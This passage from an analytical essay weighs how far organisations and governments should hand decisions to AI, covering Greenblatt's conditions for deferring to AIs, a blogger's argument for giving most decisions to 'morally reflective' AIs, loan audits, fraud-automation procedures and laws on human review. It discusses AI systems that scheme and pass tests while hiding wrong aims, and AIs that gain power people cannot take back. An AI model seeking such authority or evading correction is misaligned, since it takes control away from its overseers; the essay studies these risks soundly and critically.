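Carey wants safety to depend on something small enough to check, such as a single verified shutdown module, rather than on engineers getting all of an AI's aims and beliefs right. Other researchers have tried to build obedience into the aims themselves. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of aims guarantees that an AI accepts correction in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), these aims are ranked in strict order of priority, and the AI needn't be unsure what people want. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an AI of the off-switch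 kind will shut down when it should, under conditions that include the person never requesting a shutdown needlessly. These proofs apply to aims specified on paper, and nobody can verify whether a trained AI actually has them.

### Decisions nobody can check in time

A person with a veto has to know when to use it. Alice knows which hotels she likes, but it is much harder to know which line of research will make the next generation of AI safe, or how a government should manage the risks from AI. The results may take years, experts disagree about what would count as success, and an AI could produce plans faster than anyone could read them.

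Ryan Greenblatt considers such decisions in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation.) By full deference he means that AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing the risks and making strategic decisions. He thinks that doing this in a rush would be hugely dangerous, and that buying more time would be far better. But if nobody can buy more time, he thinks it is probably the best option left. His main conditions are roughly these:

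- The AIs aren't scheming, meaning that they aren't secretly working against people. They don't seek power for themselves, and they accept correction and shutdown through an official human channel.
- They really try to get the right answer on questions where nobody can check it.
- Their judgement is about as good as that of the best human experts in AI safety, including on questions where feedback is poor or absent.
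- All this remains true while thousands of copies do the equivalent of years of work.
- They make the next AIs more trustworthy, so that a good enough start leads to further improvement.

Greenblatt calls the last of these a "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists but unsure how hard it is to reach.

He would hand over to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum the job requires. Less capable AIs are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming, and he thinks they might still work more than 30 times as fast as people. They could then spend a long time, by their own standards, working out whether to trust smarter AIs.

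Greenblatt would rely mainly on evidence from testing how the AIs behave. This is hard because the tests have to support conclusions about tasks that nobody can check, at a scale too large to rehearse. No test can include the real consequences of building a smarter AI or lobbying a government. Testers would have to show that good behaviour on tasks they can check carries over to tasks they can't, and ideally understand why it does. They could also give an AI only the information available at some past date and see how well its reasoning would have predicted what happened next. Greenblatt expects all this to be useful for making improvements, but not to give high assurance.

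He also sets scheming aside for most of the post, assuming that other methods have ruled it out. This is a reasonable way to divide the problem, because a scheming AI would behave well in the tests, but it leaves out the hardest part of verifying an AI's aims. Assuming a good start, he gives the AIs a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with perhaps a month's lead over rival projects.

Experts in AI safety disagree strongly, so "as good as the best experts" may seem too vague a standard. Greenblatt replies that several well-known researchers disagree hugely, yet each one's judgement would probably be good enough, because evidence can settle many disputes and poor judgement would mostly waste effort. This seems too optimistic, because if one of those researchers is right that today's methods will fail on smarter AIs, following another's strategy could be fatal as well as slow.

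### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

Some forecasters distinguish two kinds of handover. People hand over trust when they put an AI in a position to do them grave harm that they couldn't stop. They hand over decisions when they let the AI's choices take effect, either officially or by approving whatever it proposes.

A bank could let an AI make many decisions without trusting it much. Suppose an AI decides every small loan, under a daily limit that it can't change. That bank places very little trust in the AI. At another bank, officers decide every loan themselves, but an AI writes and maintains the security software and could ruin the bank. Someone who asked only who approves the loans would think the second bank was more cautious.

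Being unable to verify an AI's aims is mainly a reason not to trust it. Even an AI that people could trust completely might be a poor choice to make their decisions, since an honest and obedient system could still take more risks than the bank's owners would like. The same forecasters expect powerful organisations to misjudge both trust and decision-making, giving AIs dangerous access too early and then insisting on human approval for years after it has stopped helping.

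It is not always clear when relying on others means giving up control. A company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, but few people would say that the shareholders have given up control. The employees have different interests, and anyone who joined such a plan would risk being reported by the others. Ten thousand copies of one AI may not have that safeguard, because they all share the same flaws. Splitting the work among AIs from different developers, each with narrow access, would restore some of the protection.

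### The case for reflective AIs

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes much further than Greenblatt. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because people can design them to be more virtuous than humans and because they will be cleverer and able to keep up with very rapid change.

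The AIs should also revise their values through moral argument instead of preserving ours. Bentham's Bulldog thinks most of the possible value of the future depends on hard moral questions. For example, some philosophers judge a population by its total welfare, while others think an extra life is good only if its welfare is above some level. A future that is ideal on one view could be nearly worthless, or even bad, on the other. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best world, and that a world not guided by any moral view would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise world.

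The post sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions.

| Condition | What would count as meeting it |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Consistently good behaviour in important situations where the AI could misbehave, or a reading of its motives from its internal workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | Professional philosophers rate it above the best people, or it does well on philosophy benchmarks |
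| No lock-in | It changes its values in response to new evidence |
| Coherence | Its preferences are stable and change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | It is vastly more capable than people before it takes over most decisions |
| Testing | It does well with lower stakes, such as running a company, and then advises on high-stakes decisions for a time |

These tests measure competence better than they measure moral truth. Running a company well wouldn't show that an AI has the right theory of population, and no later event would either. Philosophers' ratings come closer to testing this, but philosophers disagree about these questions, so an AI's score would partly measure how many of them shared its views.

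The no-lock-in condition also makes alignment harder to verify. People can test only the values an AI has at the time, and this AI is supposed to develop new ones. Greenblatt avoids some of this difficulty by having the AIs leave long-run questions of value to people, but Bentham's Bulldog thinks those are the questions the AIs most need to answer.

Bentham's Bulldog compares handing power to AIs with voters handing power to the people they elect. But voters can remove a government at the next election, so the comparison supports a handover that people can end. In the future the post describes, AIs gain political rights and eventually control the legal system, and people might then have no way to end the handover. People may also have a right to decide what their future is for, even if an AI would choose better. Bentham's Bulldog replies that when so much is at stake, the quality of the decisions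 may matter more than who makes them.

### The cost of waiting and the way back

Suppose handing over decisions to an AI would be worth 1 a year, but there is a 5% chance that the AI's aims are wrong, in which case handing over would cause a permanent loss of 200. If a year of testing would expose 30% of AIs with the wrong aims, it would prevent an average loss of 0.05 × 0.30 × 200 = 3. That is more than the 1 lost by waiting, so it is worth waiting. If the tests would expose only 5% of them, they would prevent an average loss of 0.5, and waiting would not be worth it. Suppose waiting also carries a 1% chance of an equally large disaster, perhaps because a less careful rival hands over decisions first. That adds 2 to the average loss from waiting, bringing it to 3, so even the better tests only break even.

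The numbers are invented, but they show that people who want to wait have to believe tests will reveal a good deal more by next year, while those who want to hurry because of rivals have to believe that the danger from rivals is large compared with the chance of handing power to an AI with the wrong aims. Greenblatt uses the term "indifference point" for the moment when handing over becomes a better bet than the alternatives, and warns that it may still be extremely risky then. Bentham's Bulldog has the opposite worry, that steps to prevent handover now make it less likely ever to happen.

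People can also make the error less permanent. If they could reverse nine out of ten failures before serious harm occurred, the better tests would save only 0.3, leaving little reason to wait for them. The AIs might hand decisions back, for example if they found they could no longer keep their successors trustworthy. But nobody should count on an AI with the wrong aims to do this, so people have to be able to take decisions back without its help.

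That ability can fade while the institutions still look intact. Someone who reviews an AI's plans gets no practice in making plans, and she may sound competent for years after losing the ability to write one. If the AI performs well, nothing reveals the loss. Boudreaux warned RAND that people may lose the skills they would need to regain control. This warning applies most strongly to the handovers that seem to be going best.

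The lender could guard against this by having its officers decide a random 5% of applications entirely without the AI. With 10,000 applications a year, the officers would decide 500. If they earned 0.5 less on each than the AI would have, the lender would lose 250 a year, about as much as from six defaults. The lender could also give the AI its authority for one year at a time, so that decisions return to the officers unless the board renews it.

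A government or an AI company could put the same kind of time limit on much larger handovers. But the limit would offer little protection if, by the time it expired, the AI ran the computers it depended on and people needed its help to switch it off.

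## Changing the division as results come in

A lender that gives its AI authority for a year at a time needs evidence to decide whether to renew that authority. The officers rejected 150 applicants whom the AI would have accepted, and nobody knows how many of them would have repaid. The repayment rate among all the applicants the AI would have accepted could therefore be anywhere from 72% to 94%, compared with 90% for the officers. The lender can narrow that range by lending to some of the applicants only the AI would accept.

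### An audit of fifty loans

Suppose the lender lends to 50 of the 150, chosen at random because the officers would probably pick the applicants they had nearly accepted. Two years later, 42 of the 50 have repaid, or 84%. If the other 100 would have repaid at the same rate, the AI's overall rate is 631/700, or about 90%, which is about the same as the officers'.

With only fifty loans, the 95% confidence interval around the 84% is wide, from about 74% to 94%, which puts the AI's overall rate between about 88% and 92%. The audit shows that the AI is very unlikely to be much worse than the officers, but not which of them is better.

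To decide whether to give the AI these 150 applications, the lender needs to know whether more than 80% of such applicants repay, since lending to them makes money only above that rate. At 84%, each loan earns 2 on average, but two more defaults among the 50 would have reduced that to zero. Even if the true rate is 84%, about one in six audits of this size will show a rate below 80%, so a lender that moved the boundary after every audit would sometimes move it for no good reason.

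The audit made a small profit, since 42 repaid loans earned 420 and eight defaults lost 320, but the lender couldn't have counted on that. If only 60% had repaid, it would have lost 500, and the borrowers who defaulted would have been left with debts and damaged credit records. In a simulation of debt collection, *JUBILEE* (2026) found that making 8% of choices at random lowered the collector's score by about 0.5–0.6%, but it didn't evaluate the effect on the cash finally collected.

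Approving loans at random has cost some lenders much more. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used records from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some that it would normally have refused. About 66% of the randomly approved borrowers fell at least three months behind on repayments, compared with 39% of the borrowers it had accepted in the usual way.

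The random loans let the researchers test models on the people who apply. Testing only on accepted borrowers made the models look better than they were. A cheaper method fills in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants many times, using probabilities from an existing credit score, and averages the results. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of borrowers, this cut the typical error in estimating a model's performance from 0.12 to 0.01. But Kozodoi and colleagues could confirm that it worked only because they had the random loans to check it against.

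### Whether old results still apply

By the time the 50 loans end, the lender may have replaced the AI that would have granted them. It can run the old files through the new AI and count how many of the 50 loans the new AI would also grant, and how many of those were repaid. This is a fair check as long as the new AI wasn't trained on those loans. But the new AI may also accept some of the 250 applicants whom both the officers and the old AI refused, and the audit included none of them. A random sample of all 400 refusals would have cost more but remained useful for longer.

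The applicants also change as interest rates rise, employers close, and people who expected a refusal start applying once they hear that the lender has become more generous. Even Monedo's random sample doesn't quite match its other records. Monedo accepted about 69% of its other applications. If every applicant it refused had turned out badly, 58% of all those applicants would have been bad, which is still less than the 66% in the random sample. The random sample must have differed in some other way, perhaps because it came from a different period.

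### Automation that needs fresh audits

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, turns these worries into a procedure for a payments company. An AI scores each payment for fraud. The company can approve low scores automatically, block high ones automatically, and send the rest to people. How far each automatic action extends depends on recent audits:

1. Pick payments to audit at random, each with the same known probability.
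2. Use only the audit results that have already arrived.
3. For each possible cut-off, count the audits and the errors and work out the average age of the evidence, within a time window chosen before anyone sees the errors.
4. Estimate how high the error rate could plausibly be, add an allowance for change since the audits, and authorise the cut-off only if the total is within the company's limit.
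5. Use the authorised cut-offs that automate the most payments. If there are none for an action, switch that action off.
6. If the ranges for approving and blocking overlap, keep automatic approval and switch off automatic blocking.
7. Send everything else to people, and count the audits of automated payments as part of their workload.

The fourth step authorises a cut-off when

U(k, n) + L × (average age of the evidence) ≤ α,

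where k is the number of errors in n audits, U is a cautious upper estimate of the error rate, L is the most that the rate could have risen per day, and α is the limit.

For example, on one day in the test data the company had 6,643 usable audits with 85 errors, or 1.28%. The upper estimate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit. With L set to zero, the procedure approved 2,777 payments automatically and left 490 to people, who also had to audit 308 of the automated ones. The evidence was about 15 days old on average, so allowing for a daily rise of even 0.007 percentage points would have ruled out that cut-off.

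Somebody has to choose L, because it can't be determined from the audits. Deng proves that past results can't guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about how that rate changes. For example, two companies could have identical records up to this morning, yet today one could approve only honest payments and the other only fraudulent ones.

The same rule would leave the lender's 150 applications with the officers if the limit were 20% defaults, because eight defaults in 50 loans give an upper estimate of about 31%, at 95% confidence for a single test. If 16% of audited borrowers kept defaulting, the lender would need about 570 audited loans to bring the upper estimate down to 20%. It would need about 2,100 if it also allowed for the default rate rising by one percentage point a year over the two years.

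Deng tested the procedure on three public transaction datasets, but simulated the audits and the delays. In the last column below, L is 2.5% of the limit per period. A period is a day for online payments, an hour for card payments and one of the dataset's time steps for Bitcoin.

| Transactions | Automated with no allowance | Reviewed by people with no allowance | Automated with an allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
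| Online payments | 84.4% | 24.1% | 5.4% |
| Card payments | 67.4% | 46.0% | 5.4% |
| Bitcoin | 81.3% | 43.1% | 59.5% |

More auditing didn't always save work. For online payments, people had to review 27.0% of cases when the company audited 5% of them, 23.2% when it audited 10%, and 37.6% when it audited 30%. With too few audits the company can't authorise much automation, and with too many the audits take up the time that automation was meant to free. Delayed results also reduced automation of the Bitcoin transactions, from 75.3% when results arrived immediately to 42.4% when they took seven periods.

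Underestimating L is dangerous. In a separate simulation, setting L at half its true value authorised unsafe automation in up to 61% of trials, compared with about 4% when L was correct. No single value suits every business. On synthetic applications for bank accounts, Deng had predicted that the largest allowance would return every case to people, but 99.2% stayed automated.

These companies might not have needed fresh audits. Cut-offs set once, from earlier audits, also kept average errors within the limits on all three sets of transactions, and automated more of the card payments (88.6%). However, the card data cover only two days, so conditions may not have had time to change.

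### Authority by degrees

Deng's procedure either authorises an action for a range of cases or doesn't. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, lets the AI's authority rise and fall gradually. The organisation keeps a reference process that it has already checked, and acts on a blend:

action = a × AI's recommendation + (1 − a) × reference recommendation.

If an AI recommends a credit limit of 10,000, the bank's usual method recommends 6,000, and a is 0.25, the customer gets 7,000. A lender can't average yes-or-no loan decisions this way, but it could let the AI decide a random quarter of the disputed applications, which would also serve as an audit.

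To choose a, the policy starts with the organisation's beliefs about current conditions and updates them by Bayes' rule. Suppose the lender puts the chance of a recession at 14%, and the AI's reading of the news favours a recession by 60 to 40. The updated chance is

(0.14 × 0.6) / (0.14 × 0.6 + 0.86 × 0.4) = 0.20.

The policy then multiplies the uncertainty of these beliefs by one plus a measure of how sharply they have just changed, and by the loss the organisation expects under them. Dixon calls the product Belief-at-Risk. The policy picks the a with the best expected return, after penalties for risk, for departing from the reference process, for the cost of intervening, and for giving the AI authority while Belief-at-Risk is high. It also considers the effect on later decisions. A cautious board can raise the penalty for giving the AI authority when Belief-at-Risk is high, without changing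 the AI.

Dixon tested the policy on investment, first in simulated markets. The table gives average yearly growth over 500 runs of each case.

| Quality of the AI | Reference process alone | AI alone | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The blend avoided most of the damage from a failing AI but missed much of the gain from a good one.

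Dixon also replayed real market history with saved AI outputs, altering them to make the AI better or worse. As intended, the policy gave the AI more weight when its outputs were reliable (0.54 on average) than when they were unreliable (0.17). But with reliable outputs, the blend's ratio of return to volatility was only 0.39, compared with 1.56 for the AI alone. In another replay, the AI's weight rose from 0.26 to 0.76 as the evidence improved from degraded to original quality, but the ratio fell from 1.54 to −0.08.

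In simulations against five simpler rules, the policy scored best in three of four settings. However, the scoring penalised giving authority to AI under elevated risk, which the policy also penalises in much the same way. On returns adjusted for volatility, the policy only tied for the best average rank with a rule that follows the AI's stated confidence.

Sensibly, changing only the AI's stated confidence did not affect its authority. But an AI that assigns extreme probabilities to market conditions can still lower Belief-at-Risk by making the organisation's beliefs look more certain. The policy relies on the AI's track record to detect this. Investors can check a forecast against prices fairly soon, but the track record available to the lender is always two years behind.

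### When to move the boundary

The lender should wait until the outcomes have matured before it hands a class of cases to the AI, because loans that look sound early may still default. It can return decisions to the officers sooner. An unusual number of defaults in the third month is already a reason to do so while it investigates.

The new cases should also resemble the ones tested. The 50 audited loans are evidence about applicants whom the AI would accept and the officers would refuse, but they provide little evidence about loans ten times as large or applicants whom both would refuse.

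The lender can stop making new loans tomorrow, but it can't reverse its mistakes by recalling the loans it has already made. Hundreds may be outstanding before the first defaults appear, so capping that number would limit the damage. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a general rule that the certainty required before an AI acts alone should never fall as the action becomes more serious. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that a system should be able to return to a safe state when its assumptions fail, and should show evidence of its side effects as well as its results.

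An average error rate can hide errors concentrated in one group. Suppose ten of the 50 audited borrowers were taxi drivers and seven of them defaulted, while only one of the other 40 did. The lender could then reasonably let the AI decide for everyone except the drivers, but it should check the pattern in another audit, because anyone who searches enough groups will find one that did badly by chance. The size of each error also matters. In Deng's card data, the fraud rate among automatically approved payments was about three times as high by value as by number of payments.

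Finally, somebody must be able to move the boundary back. That requires a named person with the authority to do it, a trigger the lender wrote down before seeing the results, and people or software ready to take over. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) proposes that an AI's permissions shrink when the evidence weakens and may grow again when it recovers. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) recommends recording results both before and after people correct them. Otherwise, officers who quietly fix the AI's mistakes can make a failing AI look sound. None of these proposals has been tested in a working organisation, but the reasons for them apply to the lender.

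The case for handing over all the disputed applications is therefore still weak, but the lender has good reason to repeat the audit, perhaps with more loans.

### What executives say they do

Most companies divide decisions without evidence of this kind. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) presents a matrix from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, based on thirty interviews with 27 executives at nine large companies. The matrix sorts decisions by ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determine the answer, and by risk, which here means how serious a mistake would be and how hard to reverse. The examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company.

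| Ambiguity | Cost of a mistake | Advice | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Automate and monitor | Grouping customers for a marketing campaign |
| Low | High | Automate within strict limits, with people handling exceptions | Changing a customer's plan |
| High | Low | Let people experiment with AI | Inventing campaign ideas |
| High | High | People lead and AI supports them | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

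The matrix helps people quickly notice when two decisions need different treatment, and it includes reversibility, which many simpler schemes leave out. It's harder to use on a single loan. The applicant at 0.82 is a low-ambiguity case if everyone accepts the estimate, but a high-ambiguity one if the evidence supports anything from 0.70 to 0.90. One wrong decision on a small loan may cost little, but a thousand wrong decisions under the same lending rule are expensive.

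The matrix also doesn't specify how much evidence should move a decision from one row to another. Sebastian and colleagues report that One NZ introduces AI agents to small groups of customers before expanding, and gives every agent a named business owner who answers for its results. One NZ also set a firm rule that it must never get a customer's price wrong. These practices fit the conditions above. But teams may give an AI more autonomy as they "gain confidence" in it, and that confidence can grow simply because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

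Interviews can show which distinctions executives find useful, what they worry about and how they describe their own arrangements, but not that the arrangements led to better decisions. Showing that would take a comparison with similar companies or decisions where the work was divided differently. In particular, the advice that people should lead when ambiguity and stakes are both high assumes that people do better in those cases. The fact-checking experiment tested that assumption by measuring people's accuracy at each level of the AI's confidence, but the interviews include no such measurement. One NZ itself has been adding automation to its network, although the matrix places network decisions among those that people should lead.

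### Narrower records and fewer practised officers

If the evidence eventually favours the AI and the lender lets it make the final decisions, the lender will see repayment only for applicants the AI accepts, and will train the next AI on those records. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that this can lead to the worst result the model allows, even if the applicants never change.

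Their proof uses a simple case that can be illustrated with loans. Of every 100 applicants, 90 rent their homes and ten own them, and all 100 would repay. The AI starts with a slight preference for owners and accepts only them. All ten repay, so retraining strengthens the preference. The AI is so simple that it can raise its estimate for owners only by lowering its estimate for renters, and since no renter gets a loan, no repayment by a renter corrects the error. If the AI had been trained the same way on the outcomes of all 100 applicants, it would have accepted everybody.

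One remedy is to assume the worst about refused applicants, within limits. If applicants with a credit score of 600 repay 80% of the time, and a difference of ten points never changes the repayment rate by more than two percentage points, then applicants with a score of 580 must repay between 76% and 84% of the time. In a lending simulation built on American credit-score data, Valdrighi and colleagues used this idea to narrow the possible repayment rate of refused applicants from between 0% and 100% to an average range of about 16% to 24%. Their AI stayed close to one that had access to every outcome. An AI retrained only on accepted applicants was further from it, and adding records from its earlier versions barely helped.

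The weak point is the limit on how quickly repayment can change between similar people. The lender can't learn this limit from accepted applicants alone, so it still needs to make some loans at random. It can make these cheaper by giving applicants who are more likely to repay a higher chance of selection. Insurers usually investigate the most suspicious claims, which can give them a false picture of fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) similarly recommends that they choose claims at random, with a higher chance for more suspicious ones. Its simulations suggest that insurers would then learn the true pattern over time, though it doesn't prove this. A lender that did the same would have to weight the results, so that a borrower with a one-in-50 chance of selection counts as 50 similar applicants.

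Random loans keep the records broad, but they don't keep officers in practice. Officers could stay in practice by deciding 5% of applications without the AI, but a staff that handles 500 a year can't immediately take over all 10,000. The lender needs a fallback for the months it would take to hire and train more people. This might be an older AI with a known record and a stricter threshold, which would lend less but probably do little harm.

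The lender could also rehearse working without the AI by switching it off for a day and counting how many applications the officers get through. Each year, it could give them old files with known results to see whether their accuracy has slipped. If new officers learn the job by studying the AI's decisions, they will tend to refuse the same people it does. The 5% of applications they decide will then produce few outcomes that the AI's records lack, and the officers will struggle to notice when it is wrong.

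## What regulators and users are told about who decides

The lender's arrangement is now hard to summarize. Its AI decides the clear cases and officers decide the rest, but officers also handle a random 5% of cases without the AI, and the lender makes a few loans only as an audit. An applicant who has just been refused would probably rather know whether a person read her file than see a brochure describe the process as "AI-assisted lending with human oversight".

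Regulators also need to know whether a person or software made the decision, because that can determine which rules apply. If software alone refused a loan, the applicant may have a right to an explanation and to have a person review the decision. If an officer refused it, the applicant may have much weaker rights. The lender therefore has a reason to say that its officers decide, and paying someone to sign off on the software's decisions may cost less than meeting the extra duties that apply to automated ones.

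### Decisions based solely on software

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

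In its December 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a gap that the word "solely" seemed to leave, where a bank buys a score from another company and has an employee sign the refusal. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a poor score for someone who was then refused a loan. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The EU court also noted that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally wouldn't have one to give.

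In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the same court later clarified what that explanation can include. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the procedure had used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. The lender's applicant could be told, for example, that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment.

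The court gave no figure for "strongly", and how often officers agree with a score is a poor measure of how strongly they rely on it. They may agree because they rely on the score or because they would have reached the same answer without it. The lender can distinguish the two by looking at applications that officers decide without the AI. Suppose those decisions match the AI's recommendation 80% of the time, while decisions by officers who see its estimate match 97% of the time on similar files. Seeing the estimate then changes about 17 decisions in every 100. If the rate were 97% in both groups, officers would hardly be relying on the AI, even though they almost never overrode it.

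In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a digital-rights group, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states dropped the change from their first compromise text, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, but part of it came back. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, kept the prohibition but relaxed what counts as "necessary" for a contract. Under the Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a company could automate such a decision even if a person could also have made it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one.

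This would matter to the lender because a loan is a contract. On a strict reading of the present text, automatic refusal isn't necessary when officers could read the applicants' files. Under the draft, the lender could let the AI refuse applicants, and those who wanted a person to decide would have to ask afterwards, which many might not do. Cigna, for example, expected only 5% of patients to appeal against its automated rejections.

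The Council approved its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reported. Talks with the European Parliament can begin only after the Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until the two agree on a text.

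The United Kingdom has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally let software make significant decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. When there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a decision, they must tell the people affected about it and let them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision came from profiling, which means using personal data to assess someone automatically. The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on what counts.

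The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. Crick quotes its view that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants the reviewer to have enough information and independence to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. An officer who sees the 0.82 before she opens the file might fall short of that standard even if she reads every page, because the number could influence how she reads. If she records her own view before seeing the number, the lender has some evidence of independence.

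These are recommendations, and the government's reply was due by 14 November, according to *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026). The deadline passed without any commitments, as the campaign group Privacy International complains in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers discipline and dismissal at work. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the bill would forbid employers to rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. Employers who rely primarily on one would have to provide human review, notify the worker and give access to the data. The reviewer would have to corroborate the decision, according to a news report (2026) republished by the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. The legislature sent it to Governor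 Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a broader version in 2025.

Corroboration is a better test than a signature because the manager has to find some support for the decision. But if the software marked an employee down for lateness and the manager consults the same attendance records, she is counting the same evidence twice. An employer might also avoid the duty to corroborate by listing the AI's score as one of four reasons and denying that it was the main one.

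### Human review as an exemption

In other laws, a person's part in the decision can take the software outside the strictest rules altogether. The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including hiring and scoring people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't "materially" influence the outcome of decisions. It must also be doing one of four kinds of limited work:

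- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone reviews it properly
- preparing for an assessment

The lender's AI can't qualify, even if the lender's officers read the files carefully. Under the same article, a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and using personal data to estimate someone's chance of repaying a loan is profiling.

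The exemption is more plausible for a tool that puts documents in order before an officer reads them. But preparatory work can decide cases. If software sorts applications into "complete" and "incomplete" and nobody opens the second pile, it has in effect refused the incomplete ones. A regulator would need to know what happens to each pile.

The company supplying the system makes this assessment itself and must document it. The Act also requires the company to register the system, which lets outsiders see that it has claimed an exemption. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed abolishing that registration duty. The EU postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection,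 cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the AI part of the package was adopted on 29 June 2026.

Congress created a similar exemption for American medical software in 2016. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate it as one. The fourth criterion is that the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The current version is dated 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

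According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth criterion, the software or its labelling state the intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm. The FDA will also consider how automated the software is and how quickly the clinician has to act, according to the National Law Review. A doctor with two minutes to treat a stroke has little time for independent review. But the agency hasn't said when a decision becomes "time-critical", as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes.

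The new guidance is more lenient in one respect. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, software previously had to offer a list of options to stay outside FDA regulation, but the agency now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other criteria. A doctor who gets a single recommendation has to think of the alternatives herself, without a list to remind her that there is a choice to make.

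The FDA's test is weak because it is based on what the software is meant to make possible, so a developer can meet it with good labelling even if most doctors never read the explanation. Clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues often followed wrong scores, which no label would have revealed. The test also doesn't help the hypothetical hospital that screens chest X-rays, because under another of the four criteria, software that analyses medical images is a device regardless of who makes the decision.

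### Decisions that only a clinician may make

Two state laws go further and reserve certain decisions for clinicians. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as not medically necessary. Insurers may use software to help, but the software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and can't rely only on group data. Arizona's HB 2175 requires an insurer's medical director to review such a denial personally and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

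Arizona's rule applies whether or not a system counts as AI. Cigna said its PxDx system only matched codes and involved no AI, but a doctor who relied solely on such a system would still break the rule. Neither law specifies how long a proper review takes. A doctor can hardly exercise independent judgement on a claim in 1.2 seconds, but might do so in 40 seconds if the claim is simple.

These laws may also require human review for some claims where it adds little. If a patient claims twice for the same scan, comparing the codes may work as well as having a doctor review the claim. But a wrong denial can deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. This is a reason to require review only for denials, as both states do.

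Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires designers of high-risk systems to ensure that people can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or stop it. It generally doesn't require a person to decide each case. The lender could let its AI grant every loan above 0.90, as long as trained staff could monitor the system and stop it. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

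The table lists records that would help an organisation show it had met each rule. The rules don't require all of these records, and a court or regulator could ask for more.

| Rule | Useful evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A comparison of decisions made with and without the score | In force; a proposed amendment is not yet law |
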